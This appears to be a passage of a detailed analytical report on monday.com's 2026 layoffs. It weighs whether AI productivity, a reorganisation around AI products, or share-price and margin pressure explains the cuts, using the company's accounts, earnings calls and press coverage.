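UC Today judged that the figures suggested "confidence rather than crisis", citing the higher margin forecast and continued hiring, but it also presented the layoffs as the company's answer to a halved share price and to AI tools that could copy its product. Shahaf drew the opposite conclusion from the same margin forecast. The higher forecast shows that management expected to keep some of the savings, but not why it made the layoffs.

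### What "AI-driven" and "financially forced" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from two ambiguous phrases. "AI-driven" layoffs can mean that software now does the employees' work, or that the company needs different employees to sell an AI product. "Financially forced" layoffs can mean that the company cannot pay salaries, or that it is profitable but its shareholders want higher profits. The table separates six meanings, first three of "AI-driven" and then three of "financially forced".

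| Meaning | Who asserted or denied it | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI took over employees' work | Zinman denied it | Cuts concentrated in jobs that AI tools can do, with output holding up afterwards | New hires in the same jobs |
| The company moved money from salaries to AI | Zinman partly accepted it, promising to reinvest savings in AI among other things | Spending on AI rising by about as much as pay falls | Savings kept as profit |
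| The company reorganised around an AI product | Zinman's own explanation | Managers leaving at a higher rate than others, and new jobs working with customers | The same layers of management with fewer people in each |
| The company was short of cash | Gogia rejected the idea of distress | Shrinking cash, or debts it could not repay | Ample cash, and share repurchases |
| Profit was under pressure | Shahaf asserted it; Zinman denied that margins were the purpose | Falling profit before the cut | Rising profit before the cut |
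| Shareholders wanted cuts | Shahaf asserted it, and the Globes headline implies it | Demands from large investors, or a plan that began after the shares fell | A plan that began before the shares fell |

Some seemingly useful evidence would fit several rows. For instance, nearly equal cuts in Israel and abroad could result from giving every department the same savings target or from removing one layer of management everywhere. The mix of jobs cut would be more informative than their location.

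Globes' third reason, a threatened business model, fits neither group, because a company that loses seats to AI has a financial problem with a technological cause. Monday.com's net dollar retention showed that it had not reached that point in July, so any effect the threat had came from what investors and managers expected to happen.

Constantin raised the possibility that monday.com was "AI washing", a term that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has applied to companies that blame AI for decisions made under other pressures. The suspicion was already common in Israel. A Globes article of 4 June, *5%–10% in high-tech could find themselves out of work this year* (Levy-Weinrib, 2026), reported that most companies gave AI as the official reason for their layoffs, while some people in the industry considered it an excuse.

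Companies that use AI as an excuse for layoffs usually say it can now do the work, but Zinman expressly declined to make that claim. The charge fits monday.com only in a weaker form, that the founders misrepresented an ordinary cut as preparation for the AI era. Walla's *Economics professor warns* (2026) reported a related concern from an economist at Google DeepMind, who saw no clear evidence yet that AI justified broad layoffs but warned that companies might cut jobs merely to look technologically advanced. Such a company would be both citing AI as a reason and trying to please investors.

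### How both accounts can be true

Shahaf and the founders both trace the layoffs back to AI. In Shahaf's account, AI makes investors worry about per-seat pricing, they sell the shares, and management cuts jobs to win them back. The layoffs are then "financially forced" in the sense that they result from shareholder pressure. In the founders' account, AI opens a new market, the company builds products for it, and the old organisation turns out to be too slow. This would make the layoffs "AI-driven" even though AI did not take over any employee's job.

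The causes in the two accounts can also reinforce each other. Fear of AI gave monday.com a reason to build an AI product quickly, and the product gave it a reason to reorganise. Investors' impatience may then have determined how soon it reorganised and how many jobs it cut. Zinman could sincerely believe in the reorganisation and still have chosen a smaller one if the shares had stayed at $147.

The overlap is only partial, because fear of AI did not cause the whole fall. Perhaps a third to a half of the 2026 share-price loss was specific to monday.com, whose growth was slowing. If shareholders were pressing for cuts because of that slowdown, the layoffs were partly a response to an ordinary business problem, and AI explains less of them.

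Zinman's account is stronger if monday.com would have launched the same AI products and cut a fifth of its staff even had its shares held their value. Shahaf's is stronger if the halving of the share price would have led to the same cuts without any change to the product. The board's papers would come closest to settling this, especially if they show when directors first discussed a reduction of this size and what reasons management gave. A discussion in late 2025, when the strategy changed, would favour the founders. One that began after the February plunge would favour their critics, and if it began in late June, it would also make Zinman's statements that month easier to believe.

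## Did monday.com need the money?

Monday.com was not short of cash when it announced the layoffs. Three weeks earlier, it had about $1.07 billion in cash and securities and no loans or bonds, and its business brought in more cash than it spent. Its holdings had shrunk by more than a third since December, but only because it had spent $735 million buying back its own shares. The layoffs were therefore not "financially forced" in the strictest sense, though the accounts contain some signs that the low share price limited the company in other ways.

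### Cash, debt and profit

The figures for December and March come from *monday.com Announces First Quarter 2026 Results*, and those for June from the second-quarter results. Marketable securities are investments, such as bonds, that a company can sell quickly.

| $ million | 31 December 2025 | 31 March 2026 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 1,503 | 997 | 853 |
| Marketable securities | 162 | 215 | 219 |
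| Cash and securities | 1,665 | 1,212 | 1,073 |
| Loans and bonds | none | none | none |
| All liabilities | 860 | 934 | 1,002 |
| Cash and securities minus all liabilities | 806 | 279 | 71 |

(Rounding explains differences of 1.)

The largest liability in June was $454 million of prepaid subscriptions, which monday.com owed customers in service, not money. Another $237 million was future office rent, and the remaining $311 million was mostly ordinary bills and accrued expenses. Monday.com could have paid all of this at once and still had $71 million left. In December it would have had $806 million left. The difference is almost exactly what it spent on repurchases.

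Profit was rising too. The company made an operating profit of $18.2 million in the first half of 2026, against a loss of $1.8 million a year earlier, and adjusted operating profit rose 28% to $110.1 million. But the full-year guidance from May, minus the first quarter's results and the second quarter's forecast, implied an adjusted operating margin of about 12% for the second half, down from 15% in the first. Although Monday.com usually beats its forecasts, an executive reading that guidance in June would have seen a forecast of shrinking margins.

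Cash flow had already weakened. Adjusted free cash flow was $155.1 million in the first half, down 11% from a year before, largely because customers were paying less in advance. The balance of prepaid subscriptions grew by $42.1 million, compared with $62.5 million in the first half of 2025, and fell slightly in the second quarter. That fits the slowdown in growth. It was a reason to watch costs, but hardly an emergency, since the company was still generating cash.

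The second-quarter accounts also suggest when the company planned the cuts. They include a $21.4 million restructuring charge, which turned an operating profit of $19.9 million into a loss of $1.5 million. Monday.com paid none of the charge in cash that quarter, so most of it was probably a write-down of office space. The quarter ended on 30 June, and a company can normally record only costs that had become probable by the end of the quarter. The restructuring was therefore probably well advanced by then, within weeks of Zinman's interviews arguing against mass layoffs.

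Yet during the same quarter the book value of monday.com's leased offices rose from $160.1 million to $202.9 million, which means it took on new space. A company running out of money would have tried to avoid new leases, though these may date from before the decision, since companies negotiate leases months ahead.

Layoffs would also have been a poor way to raise cash quickly. Assuming each job cost $150,000 a year, cutting 620 of them would save about $93 million a year, or $39 million over the last five months of 2026. Severance and related costs would take $30–35 million of that, leaving less than $10 million in 2026. The company's August forecast is consistent with this: it raised guidance for adjusted operating profit by about $44 million from May's figure but left adjusted free cash flow unchanged at $280–290 million. Adjusted operating profit excludes restructuring costs, while adjusted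 free cash flow includes severance once the company pays it.

The same contrast appeared in the third quarter. The adjusted operating margin jumped to 23.7% while free cash flow fell to 4.2% of revenue, or about $16 million, according to StockStory's *monday.com’s (NASDAQ:MNDY) Q3 2026 sales top estimates but stock drops* (2026). Severance probably explains much of the low cash flow. Adding back $30–35 million for severance would bring free cash flow to 12–13% of revenue, still a little below the second quarter's 14%. Customers were again paying more slowly than monday.com was recording revenue.

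### Where the cash went

Monday.com's board approved an $870 million share repurchase programme on 15 September 2025, five weeks after the August plunge. In a share repurchase, a company uses its cash to buy its own shares, so each remaining share represents a larger part of the business. In its notice to creditors, *monday.com Announces Board Authorization of $870 Million Share Repurchase Program* (2025), the company disclosed that the money would not come out of profits and that the programme did not satisfy the "Profit Test" in Israeli company law, which meant that creditors could object.

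Monday.com failed the test because it had lost more money over its life than it had earned, and its accumulated deficit was still $433 million at the end of 2025. It had cash because shareholders had put money in and customers paid in advance. A company can fail the test and still be able to pay every bill, but failing it does mean the board was returning capital that it could have kept as a reserve.

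The company spent about $135 million of its buyback programme in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it bought 7.27 million shares for $553 million, an average of $76 each, and in the second quarter it bought another 2.33 million for $182 million, an average of $78. These purchases used up the programme by the end of June. Without the $735 million spent in 2026, the company's cash and securities would have risen by about $142 million over the six months.

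Repurchases raise profit per share, a figure that investors watch, by reducing the number of shares. Adjusted net profit rose 13% in the second quarter, but adjusted profit per share rose 36%, from $1.09 to $1.48, and most of the difference came from the lower share count. Repurchases also reduce the cash on which the company earns interest. Net financial income halved in the second quarter, from $14.1 million to $7.0 million, probably mainly because the company held less cash.

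On 30 November 2026, with the shares again down about 50% for the year, Habib-Valdhorn reported in Globes that monday.com had approved a new share buyback programme of up to $500 million. At that day's price, the full $500 million would buy about 15.5% of the company.

In June, weeks before the layoffs, monday.com also set up monday Ventures to invest in Israeli companies developing workplace technology, as Globes' *monday.com launches $200m venture capital arm* reported. According to The Next Web's *Monday.com launches Monday Ventures, a $200m fund for workplace-AI startups*, the fund starts with $50 million, needs board approval to grow beyond that, up to $200 million, and will invest $1–5 million at a time. CTech's *Monday launches $200 million venture arm to invest in AI startups* noted that monday.com had already backed several startups. Its accounts show that it invested about $10 million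 in other companies in the first half of the year, excluding one small acquisition.

The table compares these sums with the assumed saving of $93 million a year.

| Use of cash | Amount | Equivalent in years of savings |
|---|---|---|
| Repurchases, January–June 2026 | $735 million | 7.9 |
| New repurchase programme, maximum | $500 million | 5.4 |
| Venture fund, maximum | $200 million | 2.2 |
| Venture fund, first stage | $50 million | 0.5 |

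The comparison holds even if the assumed saving per job is far off. The repurchases of early 2026 equal six years of savings at $200,000 a job and twelve years at $100,000. The second quarter's repurchases alone, made in the three months before the layoffs, cost more than a year's pay for the 620 people.

Monday.com could therefore have afforded to keep those employees for years, but their work may still not have been worth what it cost. A board can reasonably refuse to pay for work it considers wasteful, however much cash it holds. The founders gave a reason of this kind when they said the old organisation was too slow.

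The repurchases also fit Shahaf's argument in another way. In the ten months before the layoffs, the board returned far more cash to shareholders than it spent on acquisitions or startups, and it did so fastest in the quarter when the shares fell most. But directors who thought the shares were cheap would have done the same. On the eve of the layoffs, the shares bought in 2026 were worth about 5% less than the company had paid for them, and the purchases had not stopped the stock from falling to half its December price.

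### Paying employees in shares

A fall in the share price directly hurts a technology company's employees, because much of their pay may be in shares. A monday.com share award worth $100,000 in July 2025 was worth about $25,000 a year later. Options lose even more, because they let an employee buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the award. An option to buy at $291 has no immediate value when the shares trade at $73.

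The employer can then issue more shares, pay more in cash, or accept that some staff will leave for companies whose shares have held their value.

Monday.com's accounts contain several signs of the problem:

- Employees paid the company $15.4 million to exercise options and buy discounted shares in the first half of 2026, 42% less than a year earlier.
- The company's estimate of how many shares its outstanding options and awards would add fell by 61%, from 1.89 million to 0.74 million in the second quarter. The calculation leaves out most options that are worthless at the current price.
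- The cost of share-based pay fell 20% in the first half, to $70.5 million, although monday.com had hired some 650 people during 2025.

The third sign is easy to misread because accounting rules value an award on the day the company grants it. A later fall in the share price doesn't reduce the cost of old awards. A lower total suggests instead that monday.com was granting awards worth less in dollars, or that more employees were leaving before their shares vested.

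Research and development costs offer slight evidence that monday.com was paying staff less in shares and more in cash. Share-based pay fell from 28% of the department's costs to 16%, while the department's other costs rose 43%. But those other costs also include new employees' salaries, the effect of a stronger shekel and probably more spending on AI, and the accounts don't separate them.

Monday.com could have afforded to replace every share award with cash. Doing so in the first half would have cost $70.5 million and left about $85 million of adjusted free cash flow. But it would also have cut the adjusted operating margin from 15% to under 6%, because that margin leaves out share-based pay but includes salaries. A company whose investors judge it by that margin has a reason to employ fewer people once its shares lose their value as pay, even when it has a billion dollars in the bank.

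That is the most plausible way the low share price could have pushed monday.com towards layoffs, but the evidence is circumstantial. A week before the cuts, the company cancelled shares reserved for employees, which shows that the board was thinking about dilution. However, it has not publicly linked the layoffs to the cost of replacing share awards.

In August, Mann and Zinman asked shareholders to approve a plan that could raise each man's pay from $7.3 million in 2025 to $14.6 million in 2029, according to The Jerusalem Post's *After firing 600 workers monday.com CEOs seek double pay*. Boards often raise executives' pay after a share-price fall to keep those whose existing stock awards have lost value, and that may have been the purpose here. At the maximum, the two men's combined annual increase would equal the pay of nearly 100 employees at the assumed $150,000 each. The request is hard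 to reconcile with a need to save money, but it is only weak evidence of why the company cut jobs in July.

### Buying other companies

Paying for acquisitions in shares had also become more expensive. A $100 million purchase would have required new shares equal to 0.7% of monday.com in July 2025 but 3.1% just before the layoffs, because the share price had fallen and the repurchases had reduced the number of shares.

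There is no sign that the lower share price kept monday.com from making acquisitions. The company agreed in the first quarter to buy OneAI, which makes voice agents. Its second-quarter accounts show one acquisition, almost certainly OneAI, for $13.2 million in cash, or about a quarter of the cash the business generated in those three months. Monday.com might have needed to use shares for a much larger purchase, but nothing in its results suggests that it abandoned one.

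### Takeover bids and activist investors

A cheap company with a lot of cash attracts buyers, partly because its own cash can pay for some of the purchase. Take a bidder offering 30% more than monday.com's market value of $3.1 billion in late July:

- Price of all the shares: $3.1 billion × 1.3 = $4.03 billion
- Minus monday.com's cash and securities: $4.03 billion − $1.07 billion = $2.96 billion
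- Divided by expected adjusted free cash flow of $285 million: about 10

The bidder would recover its money in about ten years without any growth, and sooner if it cut costs. A year earlier, an offer on the same terms would have cost about $19.5 billion before subtracting the cash. Managers who want to keep the company independent can cut costs themselves, which raises profit and, they hope, the share price.

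An activist investor poses a similar threat at lower cost by buying a small stake, often a few per cent, and campaigning for changes such as layoffs, repurchases or a sale of the company. In July, 5% of monday.com cost about $155 million. Companies sometimes make such changes before anyone asks, and an activist would probably have demanded both monday.com's repurchases and its job cuts.

Mann and Zinman had some protection against unwanted buyers and activists. Together they owned about 13% of the shares, and repurchases increase the percentage held by anyone who doesn't sell. The company also has a "founder share that provides certain veto rights", according to its first-quarter results. A veto over a merger could stop an unwanted buyer. It would be less useful against an activist, who needs only the support of other shareholders to embarrass the management, and those shareholders owned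 most of the company.

Press coverage of the layoffs names no bidder or activist. The risk summaries in the company's quarterly results do not list either threat, although they cover the founder share, acquisitions and the difficulty of keeping skilled staff. These summaries are cautious legal texts, but monday.com does revise them, and in August it added the risk that the restructuring would fail to bring the expected benefits. Without a bid, a disclosed stake or a letter to the board, the takeover threat remains a general possibility, as it would for any software company whose shares had halved.

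One risk on the list does connect a low share price to large cash holdings. Monday.com could become a "passive foreign investment company", a category in American tax law that can mean heavier taxes for American shareholders. A foreign company falls into this category if, for example, at least half its assets by value are passive ones such as cash. For a listed company, the total value of the assets is roughly its market value plus its liabilities, so a falling share price raises the proportion of cash even if the amount of cash stays the same.

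In late July that proportion was about 26% ($1.07 billion of cash and securities out of a total of about $4.1 billion). If monday.com had made no repurchases in 2026 and its share price had been the same, it would have been about 38%. The risk gave the board another reason to spend cash on repurchases, but no reason to cut jobs, since the savings would only have added to the cash.

### The strong shekel

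Monday.com reports in dollars and earns most of its revenue in them, but it pays its Israeli employees in shekels. When the shekel rises, the same salary costs more dollars. For example, a salary of 40,000 shekels a month costs $10,000 at a hypothetical rate of four shekels to the dollar, and $12,500, a quarter more, at 3.2. Monday.com had 55% of its staff in Israel at the end of 2025, so it was heavily exposed to a rise in the shekel.

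Currency movements took about 1.9 percentage points (roughly $6.7 million) off the adjusted operating margin in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.1 points (roughly $7.7 million) in the second. Without them, the second-quarter margin would have been about 19% instead of 17%. But the weak dollar also added about 1.1 points to second-quarter revenue growth, because sales in other currencies converted into more dollars.

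At that pace, the currency effect would cost nearly $29 million over a full year, or about 30% of the assumed saving from the layoffs. That is large enough to matter to a company whose investors were watching its margin. But monday.com had already allowed for this cost in May, when it assumed in its guidance that exchange rates would take one to two points off the margin for the year. It made the same assumption in August.

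By Globes' count of the Israeli jobs, monday.com cut its staff at almost the same rate in Israel and abroad. This is a better test of whether the expensive shekel caused the layoffs, because a company cutting jobs for that reason would save most by cutting them in Israel, and might move some of the work abroad.

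## Had AI changed the work enough to explain the cuts?

In November 2025 monday.com expected to increase its staff by almost a fifth in 2026, but by August 2026 it expected to end the year with a staff a fifth smaller. AI had made its developers faster and taken over some of its sales work, but probably not enough to explain such a large change. Some of the work disappeared because the company chose to put less effort into small customers, a shift that had begun before it rebuilt its product around AI.

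### From hiring a fifth to cutting a fifth

Eliran Glazer, the finance chief, discussed staffing on the company's results calls. The November figures below come from Refinitiv StreetEvents' *Q3 2025 monday.com Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), the May figures from LSEG StreetEvents' *Q1 2026 monday.com Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and the August figures from VectorShift's transcript.

| Date of call | Latest headcount | Forecast |
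|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2025 | 3,018 (September) | Up about 30% in 2025 and "closer to 20%" in 2026 |
| 11 May 2026 | 3,211 (March) | "Largely flat" for the rest of 2026 |
| 10 August 2026 | 3,169 (June) | About 20% lower at the end of 2026 than at the end of 2025 |

The company ended 2025 with 3,155 employees. Growth of 20% would have taken it to about 3,790 by the end of 2026, but the August forecast implies about 2,520. The difference is roughly 1,270 jobs, and layoffs account for only half of it. Most of the rest were jobs that monday.com had planned to create but dropped from its plans by May.

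Cutting 620 people from the June headcount leaves about 2,550, already close to the year-end figure in the August forecast. The promised hiring would therefore do little more than replace people who left for other reasons.

Slower sales growth explains only part of the change in hiring plans between November and May. In November, Monday.com was aiming for revenue of $1.8 billion in 2027, which required growth of about 21% a year. In May it forecast 19–20% for 2026. Expected sales growth had fallen by only a point or two, while planned growth in staff had fallen from about 20% to 2%. But the company had dropped its 2027 target in February, and expecting slower growth in 2027 would have given it a reason to hire less in 2026.

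Glazer attributed the flat headcount to productivity gains from AI. Howard Ma, an analyst at Guggenheim Securities, pointed out on the same call that keeping headcount flat should also help the company absorb the strong shekel, higher cash taxes and the loss of interest on cash spent on share repurchases. Glazer agreed that it would help somewhat, mostly in 2027. Hiring fewer people therefore helped profit even if AI made it possible.

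### Hiring less is easier than cutting jobs

Glazer wrote in *monday.com Announces First Quarter 2026 Results* that AI had shown "we can grow revenue without growing headcount in lockstep". In July, Zinman denied that AI was replacing people. The two statements are compatible, because a company can grow without hiring or dismissing anyone.

Cutting a fifth of the staff requires a much larger gain. Suppose the amount of work grows by 20%, in line with revenue:

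- With the same staff: 1.20 ÷ 1.00 = 1.20, so each employee must do 20% more.
- With a fifth fewer staff: 1.20 ÷ 0.80 = 1.50, so each employee must do 50% more.

Mann said in May that output per developer had risen by 32% since 2025 and that new products reached the market in 38% less time. A 32% gain across the whole company would be enough for the first case but not the second. Engineering, product and design staff made up only 28% of the workforce, and the company gave no comparable figure for other staff.

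The calculation probably overstates the gain needed, because work rarely grows as fast as revenue. A price rise increases revenue without creating more work, and one large account usually takes less effort to serve than many small ones worth the same in total.

The timing makes it harder to argue that AI replaced the workers who were laid off. In May, management thought AI had made employees productive enough that the company could stop adding staff. Ten weeks later, it cut a fifth of its workforce. Either AI had become far more useful to the company in that time, which management did not claim, or something other than AI had changed.

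A survey by the Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, found that AI was still not the main reason for layoffs at Israeli technology companies in the first half of 2026, but had a growing influence on their hiring and employment decisions. Software companies laid off 6.6% of their staff in those six months, compared with 1.1% at hardware companies.

### What AI was already doing inside monday.com

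Engineers at monday.com and Amazon Web Services described monday.com's coding agents in an article republished as HKU SPACE's *AI Teammates*. Nine in ten of the employees who build the product used AI coding tools every month; a year earlier, about half did. Code changes submitted per engineer had risen by more than 50%. That is much more than Mann's 32%, perhaps because a count of changes ignores how large or useful each one is.

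One agent, Morphex, submitted more changes a month than most engineers, and 19 out of 20 of them went into the product automatically after passing the company's checks. But only about 30% of the changes from the company's busiest agents as a group were accepted. Roughly three-quarters of those needed no human editing, so about 22% of all the changes the group submitted went in unedited.

By the end of March, agents were producing code faster than people could approve it. That gave monday.com a reason to automate more of the checking, which it was trying to do, but also a reason to keep engineers who could judge the agents' work. The article describes AI changing what engineers do, but it doesn't show that the company could manage with a fifth fewer of them.

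The evidence for replacement is stronger in sales. In the sales-technology podcast *Rebuilding GTM with AI at Monday.com with Oran Akron*, Akron, who leads monday.com's use of AI in sales and marketing, told the gtm engineer about an agent called Amanda. Amanda talks to people who enquire about the software, assesses whether they are likely to buy and books meetings for the sales staff. It does this in two minutes, down from 24 hours under the old process.

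Akron's team gave Amanda more enquiries only once its results were at least as good as those of the company's best human sales staff, and it came to handle most of them. It also let monday.com expand sales into new languages without hiring local teams. Another agent researched possible customers and suggested how to approach them, though sales staff could ignore its advice.

Amanda was therefore doing work that people used to do. The podcast does not cover what happened to those people, and they may have moved to other jobs. If monday.com laid off some of them in July, Zinman's denial would be wrong in their case, even if it was true for most of the 620.

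### Who lost their jobs

In August, Casey George, the chief revenue officer, gave the most specific account of the cuts. In his part of the company, they fell on managers, people serving smaller customers, and staff without personal sales targets, such as those who train sellers or analyse their results. George wanted outside partners, which sell and set up monday.com's software, to take on more of the small accounts because that was cheaper.

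AI most plausibly replaced people among staff without quotas, because Akron's agents were doing similar supporting work. But monday.com also had fewer enquiries to handle, as demand from online searches had been weak since 2025. This would have reduced the need for some of these employees even without AI.

When an analyst asked which departments had lost the most people, George described only his own department. Sales, marketing, customer service and partnerships together employed just over 1,000 people, according to the gtm engineer. Even if a third of those people had been laid off, that would account for only a little over half of the 620 job cuts.

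Managers cannot account for all the rest. Almost every employee has a manager, so the number of managers is roughly the number of staff divided by the average number who report to each one. Monday.com's 3,169 employees would need about 630 managers if each had five direct reports, and about 400 if each had eight. Even that large a change would remove only about 240 management jobs, or under 40% of the total. The real averages are unknown, and some managers may have stayed on in other roles.

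Some engineers or product staff probably lost their jobs too. Mann said in August that most of the research and development staff worked in Israel. If four-fifths of the 875 people in engineering, product and design were there, and monday.com had spared them all, the 350 job losses in Israel would have amounted to a third of its other employees there, compared with a rate of 19% abroad. The cuts in Israel were more likely spread across departments. Israel National News reported that most of the 350 worked in the Tel Aviv offices, but that is weak evidence of what jobs they did, since the head office is there.

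At the end of 2025, monday.com was still adding research and development staff to improve its AI, according to Barchart's *MNDY Q4 deep dive*. Any engineering cuts in July would therefore have reversed recent hiring.

Customer support suffered after the layoffs, whether or not they included many support staff. In July, UC Today had advised customers to watch whether monday.com kept its account teams and still handled urgent problems as quickly. By November, management had acknowledged that the cuts disrupted support and made the sales force less productive, according to FinancialContent's *MNDY Q3 2026 deep dive* (2026). Management expected productivity to improve.

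That disruption is some evidence against the claim that the old organisation mainly wasted time. If the employees who left had mostly been attending unnecessary meetings, customers should hardly have noticed. But any company that loses a fifth of its staff at once will have some confusion while others take over their accounts, so one poor quarter can't show whether the claim is true. Revenue was $377.5 million, above the forecast of $368–370 million, but customers on annual contracts keep paying for months even if the service gets worse.

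### The new organisation

The founders said they made the cuts because selling AI required a different kind of company. By August, Monday.com had made several changes that fit this explanation. It had given the CRM and the service product separate developers, sales plans and investment budgets so that each would depend less on other teams. It was also hiring engineers to work directly with customers on using AI agents, because many customers wanted AI but did not know how to introduce it.

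In August Zinman described this group of engineers as new, with only a few completed projects. By November the group was called monday Frontier, and the company was expanding it. These jobs would not have existed without the AI product, and they are good evidence that the reorganisation was real.

The customer-facing engineers and separate product units are weaker evidence that AI explains the layoffs. The engineers add to the staff, and separate units usually have to duplicate some jobs that a shared team would do once. The savings have to come from simpler coordination, which is harder for outsiders to see. Zinman said teams were already moving faster, but gave no figures.

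AI also changed demand for one of the older products. Zinman said monday dev was getting less attention because software developers had changed the way they work over the past year. The company continued to sell it while reconsidering its strategy. Any jobs lost there would result from customers' use of AI, which had made the product less suited to them, rather than from AI taking over the work of monday.com's own employees.

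### How much AI was the company selling?

AI products supplied 10% of the net growth in annual recurring revenue in the first quarter and 17% in the second. On the August call, Taylor McGinnis of UBS estimated that they made up only about 1% of total annual recurring revenue, which would be about $15 million of $1.5 billion.

Little of this came from the agents that were now central to the product. They went on sale about a week before the May call, so the first-quarter figure came entirely from older tools such as Sidekick. In August, Mann said customers were buying extra credits when they used up their first bundle, but the numbers were still small and he could not predict how sales would develop over the next year.

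When monday.com cut the jobs, about 99% of its annual recurring revenue still came from its existing business. The company still needed people to sell and support those subscriptions, and AI products had not replaced that work. The founders were organising the company for the sales they expected in the future.

Third-quarter results made that bet look better. FinancialContent reported that AI products had reached $36 million of ARR, more than twice the August estimate. That was about 2.4% of the $1.51 billion it gave for total ARR. The total is probably an estimate, since it is exactly four times the quarter's revenue, but a slightly different total would barely change the share. More than 30% of customers paying over $50,000 a year, or at least 1,500 of 5,038, were also buying credits.

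Those sales came too late to have caused a decision in July, and some may have resulted from the reorganisation. They show that the founders had a real product to organise around, though it was still a small part of the business.

### Cuts that came from the move to larger customers

The clearest reason for cutting staff who served small customers is that each of those customers pays little. The averages below use March customer figures and estimate total ARR as four times first-quarter revenue.

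| Customers | Approximate number | Share of ARR | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ten users | 185,000 | 18% | $1,400 |
| More than ten users, up to $50,000 a year | 60,500 | 40% | $9,300 |
| Over $50,000 a year | 4,547 | 42% | $130,000 |

A salesperson who costs $150,000 a year could cover that cost with a couple of the largest accounts, but would need more than 100 of the smallest. Most very small customers sign up without help, so the choice between using a salesperson and using a partner matters most for mid-sized customers.

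Monday.com had been moving towards larger customers for years. In November 2025, Zinman said this had seemed a stretch three years earlier, and that the company was shifting its marketing money towards bigger opportunities. In February 2026, according to VectorShift, management expected demand from small customers to stay weak all year and said it was moving more investment to larger ones. In August, George described the changes as a continuation of the past year's work "with some acceleration".

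By that account, the July cuts among staff serving small customers followed mainly from a strategy that predated the AI Work Platform. The same is probably true of some supporting sales jobs. AI gave the company another reason to take that strategy further, because sending an engineer to help with agents makes sense for a $130,000 account but not for a $1,400 one. Larger customers were also more willing to pay for both credits and seats. Without AI, monday.com would probably still have cut some of these jobs, but perhaps fewer or later.

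If monday.com only wanted to move staff from small customers to large ones, it should have been hiring more people to sell to large ones. On the August call, its executives gave different forecasts for that hiring. George expected the number of staff selling to medium-sized and large customers to grow over the year. Zinman, asked whether the number selling to the largest customers would keep growing by more than 20% a year, said it would be flat. Both could be right if the growth came early in the year or among staff serving medium-sized companies. But with a flat sales force for the largest customers, monday.com was not simply moving the jobs it had cut to the part of the business it most wanted to expand.

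The approach also fits poorly with the new focus on the CRM. In May, Zinman said the CRM was growing mostly among small and medium-sized businesses, while the service product earned about 70% of its ARR from medium-sized and large ones. By August, new sales of both products had softened, partly because of weak demand from smaller customers. Monday.com was therefore giving the CRM its own team while withdrawing staff from many of the businesses most likely to buy it. In the third quarter, more small customers left and fewer joined, which management attributed partly to its decision to give them less priority.

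## Where did the savings go?

In July, Zinman promised to put the "vast majority" of the savings back into the business. If monday.com had done that straight away, its total costs would have stayed about level, but they fell in the next quarter and adjusted operating profit rose by 46%. The company had set no deadline, so it may still spend the money later, but most of the savings in 2026 seem to have become profit.

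### What the company promised

On the August results call, Derrick Wood, an analyst at TD Cowen, asked where the savings would go and what would happen to the margin in 2027. Glazer put the saving at $100 million a year, which is about $161,000 for each of the 620 jobs. In VectorShift's transcript he calls this the saving "from a growth perspective", but he probably said "gross", meaning before any reinvestment. He repeated that the vast majority of it would go into talent, products and AI, and he expected the margin to widen again in 2027.

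Mann had said earlier on the call that the company would reinvest "most" of the savings. "Most" of $100 million could be $51 million, while the other promise, "the vast majority," suggests at least $80 million.

Management also did not define reinvestment. Glazer said that AI was expensive and that its cost would reduce the savings. But monday.com's spending on AI would probably have risen even without the layoffs. If the company counts that increase as reinvestment, it can keep its promise without spending more than it would have otherwise.

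The money for "talent" cannot have been mainly for new jobs, at least in 2026. $80 million would pay for about 500 people at the average cost of the jobs cut, yet Glazer expected headcount to end the year about 20% down. The money would have to go on higher pay or more expensive specialists, such as the engineers who help customers set up AI agents.

Zinman's answer about product spending was also hard to reconcile with the promise. Scott Berg of Needham asked how long research and development would keep taking a growing share of revenue, which had risen to 23% in the second quarter from 20% a year before. Zinman expected no meaningful increase. If he meant in dollars, little of the saving would go into developing products. He may instead have meant the share of revenue, in which case spending would still grow with sales. At the 14.5% growth that analysts expected in November, according to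 StockStory, research and development would cost about $48 million more a year, but a growing software company would normally spend more on its product each year even without layoffs.

### Three increases in the profit forecast

Monday.com raised its forecast for 2026 adjusted operating profit three times between February and August. The table's dollar figures for February and July are calculated from the forecast margin and revenue.

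| Date of forecast | Adjusted operating profit | Adjusted operating margin | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | about $160–175 million | 11–12% | $1,452–1,462 million |
| 11 May | $185–191 million | about 13% | $1,466–1,474 million |
| 22 July | about $220 million | about 15% | growth forecast unchanged |
| 10 August | $230–234 million | about 16% | $1,466–1,474 million |

The forecast had therefore risen by one or two percentage points before the company announced any layoffs. Part of the increase on 22 July also came from the second quarter, which had ended three weeks earlier with profit $14 million higher than the company had forecast. Management probably knew this by then, at least roughly. The new forecast was about $32 million above May's, so more than two-fifths of the increase may have had nothing to do with the job cuts. This weakens Shahaf's best evidence, that the margin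 forecast went up on the day of the layoffs.

Glazer did connect the rest to the cuts. He told Wood that the company had raised the 2026 margin because of the "partial year benefit of the restructuring".

### How much of the August forecast came from the layoffs?

The calculation starts from the midpoint of each forecast. *monday.com Announces First Quarter 2026 Results* forecast $46–48 million for the second quarter, and the company earned $61.1 million.

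- Increase in the full-year forecast: $232 million − $188 million = $44 million
- Second-quarter profit above forecast: $61 million − $47 million = $14 million
- Increase left for the second half: $44 million − $14 million = $30 million

A saving of $100 million a year comes to at most $44 million between 22 July and the end of the year. The full-year forecast also rose by $44 million, but this is a coincidence, because $14 million of that increase came before the cuts.

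If monday.com reinvested 80% of the saving, it would keep at most $9 million in 2026, or $22 million if it reinvested only half. The forecast for the second half rose by $30 million, so management either planned to keep more than half of the saving that year or expected to save money elsewhere too.

The $44 million is also an upper limit, because employees normally stay on the payroll during a notice period. If that period averaged a month, the 2026 saving would be about $36 million. Adjusted operating profit leaves out severance, which would use up about a third of the first year's saving. Exchange rates probably explain little of the increase, since the company had not changed its assumption about them.

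The company lowered its spending plans by more than profit alone shows. Second-quarter revenue was almost $10 million above forecast, but monday.com did not change its full-year revenue forecast, which meant lowering its forecast for the second half by the same amount. Glazer told Berg that the layoffs would have a short-term impact and also mentioned the fading effect of past price rises. The table shows what each full-year forecast implied for the second half, with costs before share-based pay and restructuring charges.

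| Second half of 2026, $ million | Implied in May | Implied in August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 764 | 754 | −10 |
| Adjusted costs | 672 | 632 | −40 |
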